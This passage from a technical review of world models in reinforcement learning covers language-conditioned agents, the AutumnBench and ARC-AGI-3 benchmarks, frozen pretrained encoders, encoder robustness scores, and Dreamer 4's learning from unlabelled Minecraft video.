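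Six and colleagues did not test whether a program written for one environment works in an altered one, and they leave that question to future work. A rule about the cell ahead should still hold after a wardrobe is moved.

### Reading about the new environment

Someone could also tell the robot that the floor is slippery. The sentence would serve the same purpose as the context vectors that gave DreamerV3 the strength of gravity, and people find sentences easier to supply than vectors.

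*Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (Nguyen and Lee, 2025) tests this in MESSENGER, a game on a 10 by 10 grid. The agent has to collect a message from one figure, take it to another and avoid an enemy. A short manual describes each figure in one sentence, for example that the ferry chasing the agent is the enemy. In the next game, the ferry may be the goal and may stand still.

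Their agent, LED-WM, is a version of DreamerV3 with no image decoder and an encoder that matches figures to sentences. It uses each figure's symbol and the way it moves. For a figure at $p_i$ that was at $p_i^-$ one step earlier, and an agent at $p_a$, it calculates

$$D_i = \frac{p_i - p_a}{\lVert p_i - p_a \rVert} \cdot \frac{p_i - p_i^-}{\lVert p_i - p_i^- \rVert}.$$

This number is 1 when the figure moves directly away from the agent and −1 when it moves directly towards the agent, wherever on the grid this happens. The encoder places the information from the matching sentence in the figure's cell, and the rest of the world model works from that.

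These are the shares of unseen games that each agent won. Stage 3 has five figures instead of three. EMMA and CRL are model-free agents that also read the manual.

| Agent | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA | 85% | 45% | 10% |
| EMMA, trained on easier games first | 88% | 95% | 22% |
| CRL | 88% | 76% | 32% |
| LED-WM | 100% | 52% | 35% |

Stage 2 is the hardest test of a new context. In every training game, one figure chases the agent, one flees and one stands still, but the test games use other combinations, such as three chasers. LED-WM won 97% of unseen games that kept the training combination, but its win rate was 45 percentage points lower with the new combinations, even though each type of movement was familiar. Nguyen and Lee suspect that LED-WM had learned shortcuts such as "a dog is always the goal". CRL has a mechanism for preventing such shortcuts. EMMA did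 better still after practising on easier games, so a world model was not necessary for this kind of generalisation.

LED-WM did much better in MESSENGER-WM, a version whose training games include more than one combination of movements. An agent that wins every game scores about 1.5. LED-WM averaged 1.31 when familiar figures appeared together for the first time, and 1.16 when their roles and movements were also new. The best earlier agent with a world model averaged 1.18 and 0.62. The agent needs varied training games to learn to use the manual's descriptions of the figures.

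An agent whose world model takes a game's manual as input can also practise the game before playing it. Young and colleagues' agents could start imagined rollouts only from stored states, but LED-WM can start them from a new game's first screen and manual. Nguyen and Lee tried this and found a tiny benefit. The average score rose from 1.448 to 1.451 in games with familiar movements. In the games with five figures, it rose from −0.11 to −0.01, which is within the variation between runs.

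As with Pinductor, the agent receives symbols on a grid rather than camera images, and someone has to accurately describe in writing everything that matters.

### How people compare

People can usually tell within moments that a drawer has moved or a door now opens the other way. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutumnBench, which measures this ability with 129 tests, three in each of 43 small grid worlds. The player first explores a world without rewards or a time limit, and can restart it. The player then takes a test in a modified version of the same world.

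In one test, the player has to fill in hidden parts of a scene, and in another, find a series of actions that reaches a given arrangement. The third test is the closest to the polished-floor example. The rules of the world change at some point, and the player has to report when events first differ from what the old rules would produce. Memorising a good route would give the player no basis for an answer.

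On AutumnBench, 517 people did substantially better than five leading AI models. Warrier and colleagues attribute the gap to how the models explored and revised their beliefs. Extra computing time helped the models in only some of the worlds. Nobody seems to have published AutumnBench scores for the strongest models of late 2026, so the gap may have closed since.

The gap has closed on a similar benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the aim. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) bases the score on the number of actions. If the human benchmark for a level is $h$ actions and the AI system needs $a$, the level earns $(h/a)^2$, up to a limit of 115%. A system that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 earns 1%.

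In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.78%. By November, according to ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, GPT-6.2 had scored 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. Many smaller models released that autumn scored below 10%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. As it played, it wrote down the positions of objects and the rules they followed in its own compact shorthand, then used those notes to plan. In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added modules for combat and for moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened. Tycho, an outside entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, can have a second program build and test an executable world model of the game it is playing. Tycho scored 100%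 on the public demonstration games in July.

GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% when only its own written notes carried over between moves, and up to 99.9% when the system also preserved its hidden reasoning.

These systems learn a game's rules while they play, without changing their weights, and succeed where most of the agents in earlier sections fail. But they start with knowledge from an enormous amount of earlier training, and the games have clean, abstract graphics and fully predictable rules. ARC Prize itself says that the benchmark doesn't represent the complexity of the real world. The results are good evidence that explicit rules worked out during play carry over to new situations, but they don't show that a robot could extract such rules from camera images.

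### Do frozen encoders help?

For camera images, the most common way to borrow knowledge is to use a pretrained encoder. DINOv2 and similar encoders were trained on pictures of walls in many colours, so they might provide some of the evidence that a robot can't get from one house. Studies of model-based agents have reached different conclusions about whether this works.

Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found no benefit from pretrained encoders. They replaced most of the encoder in DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 with a frozen pretrained one and trained a single linear layer to connect it to the rest of the agent. They tested many encoders, including DINOv2, CLIP (trained on pictures with captions) and VC-1 (designed for robots), on ten tasks with simulated bodies, robot arms and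 a building with several rooms. The agents with frozen encoders mostly learned no faster than ordinary ones. In new visual conditions, encoders learned from scratch did better on average than any of the frozen ones, including one pretrained on images from the same tasks.

Later results, however, favour pretrained encoders. Srivastava and colleagues found that DINOv2 made TD-MPC2 much more robust in their altered houses. In Nazirjonov and colleagues' tests, both models with frozen encoders did far better than LeWM. Jones, Zhou and Pattinson, who measured DreamerV3's losses in a driving task, also concluded that pretrained encoders help with generalisation.

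The studies gave their agents very different training:

| Study | Appearance during training | How the agents learn | Effect of frozen encoders on new looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues | 80% of the available variations | From rewards | No gain, often a loss |
| Srivastava and colleagues | One look for each house | From rewards | Large gain with DINOv2 |
| Nazirjonov and colleagues | One look | From demonstrations, without rewards | Much smaller losses |

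The first difference probably matters most. Schneider and colleagues randomised the colours and sizes in the control tasks, trained on 80% of the variations and tested on the other 20%. An encoder trained from scratch on that much variation can learn that colour is irrelevant, and many of the test colours are probably close to ones in its training data, so a frozen encoder has little to add. In Srivastava and colleagues' houses, only a frozen encoder had been trained on other wall colours. None of these studies tested this explanation directly by training the same agents on one appearance and on many, each with and without a frozen encoder.

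Schneider and colleagues offer a different explanation, that frozen encoders discard information about rewards. An encoder trained to recognise objects may give nearly the same output for an upright pole and one that leans slightly, although the reward depends on the difference. To check this, they measured prediction errors on a pendulum task. Agents whose encoders gave larger reward errors on that task tended to do worse overall (correlation −0.66). Errors in predicting the next latent state were only weakly correlated with overall performance (−0.22), and that correlation could easily be chance.

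This may well explain why frozen encoders hurt on the control tasks, which depend on exact angles. But it can't be a general obstacle, because TD-MPC2 with DINOv2 also had to predict rewards in the houses, and it almost always succeeded there before anything changed. Finding a bed takes less precision than balancing a pole. DINO-WM and SlotContrast-WM avoid the problem because they plan towards a goal without predicting rewards.

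The mismatch between the encoders' training images and the task images is a less convincing explanation. None of the encoders had trained on anything like the cartoonish bodies in the control tasks, but frozen encoders helped on Push-T, whose flat shapes are just as unlike photographs. Schneider and colleagues also tested agents on robot-arm tasks, which resemble some of the encoders' training data, but every agent scored too low on those tasks to tell us much about generalisation.

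The choice of encoder also matters, as it did in the repainted houses. Schneider and colleagues found that encoders trained on more diverse data performed better under new conditions.

### Measuring an encoder before training the agent

*How Representational Priors Shape Generalization in World Action Models* (Chun, Jeong and Kim, 2026) proposes a way to predict which pretrained networks will be robust. World action models are robot controllers built from large networks that generate or edit images or video. They learn to predict future images and to output actions. Unlike most of the agents discussed so far, their policies learn by imitating demonstrations, without rewards.

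Before training a controller, the researchers gave the network 40 ordinary scenes and recorded its internal features. These define a set of directions, the ones along which normal scenes differ from one another. Then they changed the camera angle, background, lighting or image noise and measured how far the features moved. If $d$ is that movement and $Pd$ is the part of it that lies along the normal directions, the score is

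$$q = 1 - \frac{\lVert Pd \rVert^2}{\lVert d \rVert^2}.$$

Suppose new wallpaper moves the features by 3 units along a direction that normally distinguishes a full table from an empty one, and by 4 units along a direction in which ordinary scenes never vary. Then $q$ is 1 − 9/25 = 0.64. A higher $q$ means a smaller share of the change could be mistaken for a real difference between scenes, so the change should be easier for the controller to ignore.

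Chun and colleagues compared nine networks on simulated robot-arm tasks. These are the averages over the four kinds of change for five of them:

| Network | Score before training | Success in changed scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2 (generates video) | 0.594 | 46.5% |
| FlashMotion (generates video) | 0.645 | 64.0% |
| FLUX.2 without its pretraining | 0.724 | 63.9% |
| Kiwi-Edit (edits video) | 0.786 | 77.1% |
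| FLUX.2 (edits images) | 0.799 | 89.0% |

Across all nine networks, the correlation between the score and later success is 0.91. Without the best and worst, it falls to 0.76, which is still high but based on only seven networks.

The two versions of FLUX.2 give the clearest evidence for pretraining, because they share a design. Pretraining raised success from 56.8% to 84.9% with new backgrounds and from 71.4% to 98.5% with new lighting. However, the comparison doesn't include success in unchanged scenes, so part of the gain may come from a controller that is better at the task everywhere. Pretraining also doesn't guarantee robustness, since the pretrained Wan2.2 did worse than FLUX.2 without pretraining, though their designs differ. Chun and colleagues describe their results as observational because the networks differ in data, size and structure.

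### Learning from video without actions

A world model also has to predict the effects of actions, but most video doesn't record actions. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) tested how well a model generalizes what it learns about these effects from a small amount of action-labelled video. Their agent, Dreamer 4, has a world model with 2 billion parameters, trained on 2,541 hours of video of people playing Minecraft. The model learns from the player's mouse and keyboard actions when the recording includes them, and otherwise from the images alone.

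They tested the model's predictions 16 steps ahead, using the real actions, and placed the results on a scale

$$\frac{m - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{all}} - m_{\text{none}}},$$

where $m$ is the accuracy of the model, $m_{\text{none}}$ that of a model trained without any actions, and $m_{\text{all}}$ that of a model trained with all of them. With actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, Dreamer 4 reached 85% on a measure of pixel accuracy (PSNR) and 100% on a measure of visual structure (SSIM).

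Next they trained Dreamer 4 on video from all three regions of Minecraft, but with actions only for the Overworld, where most of the game takes place. The Overworld has forests, deserts and oceans. The Nether is a cavern of lava and red blocks, and the End has yellow ground and black towers. In the Nether and the End, Dreamer 4 still reached 76% on PSNR and 80% on SSIM.

What the model learned about the effects of actions in one region carried over to places with different colours, textures and objects. Many of these effects are probably changes of view, since moving the mouse turns the picture the same way everywhere. But the model needed video of the new regions, and when Hafner and colleagues trained it on the Overworld alone, its predictions in the Nether were poor. This kind of transfer is useful for a robot whose owners can film a house but can't let it practise there. It doesn't help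 an agent that first sees the green hallway after training has ended.

### Convincing video and successful control

A generated video can look right and still be wrong about what an action does. Hafner and colleagues had a person play inside several Minecraft world models and attempt tasks such as digging a pit or building a small wall. In one model, Oasis, the player placed a few blocks and large structures appeared that nobody had built. The model seemed to predict what players usually build instead of what this player did, much like the Push-T models that could predict an expert's next picture without using the action. The player completed 5 of the 16 tasks in the larger version of Oasis and 14 in Dreamer 4.

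In that test, a person made all the decisions. Dreamer 4's own policy, which trained on imagined rollouts and never practised in the game, had a harder task. It had to start with nothing in a random new world and find a diamond within an hour. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of attempts, made an iron one in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. No earlier agent had found a diamond without practising in the game. But only about one in forty of the attempts that produced an iron pickaxe went on to a diamond, so a world model accurate enough for a person to complete short tasks doesn't ensure success on long ones.

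Hafner and colleagues also trained policies to imitate players, starting either from Dreamer 4's world model or from Gemma 3, a general model for images and text that had far more pretraining. The policy that started from the world model did better. As with MuZero on Procgen, learning to predict produced useful latent states even without planning or imagined practice. The result also suggests that borrowing pretrained vision is not always the best choice when there is plenty of video from the environment.

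Large video models have a mixed record when a robot's surroundings change. In Chun and colleagues' tests, the controller built on the video generator Wan2.2 succeeded 78.2% of the time under new lighting but only 16.4% when the camera moved. One built on MAGI-1, another video generator, succeeded 87.4% and 67.9% of the time under the same two changes. These success rates don't measure how realistic the generated videos were, and few benchmarks measure both. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026) surveys 160 benchmarks, of which 34 evaluate world models and 122 evaluate policies or agents. Only four connect the quality of a model's predictions to the success of the actions that depend on them.
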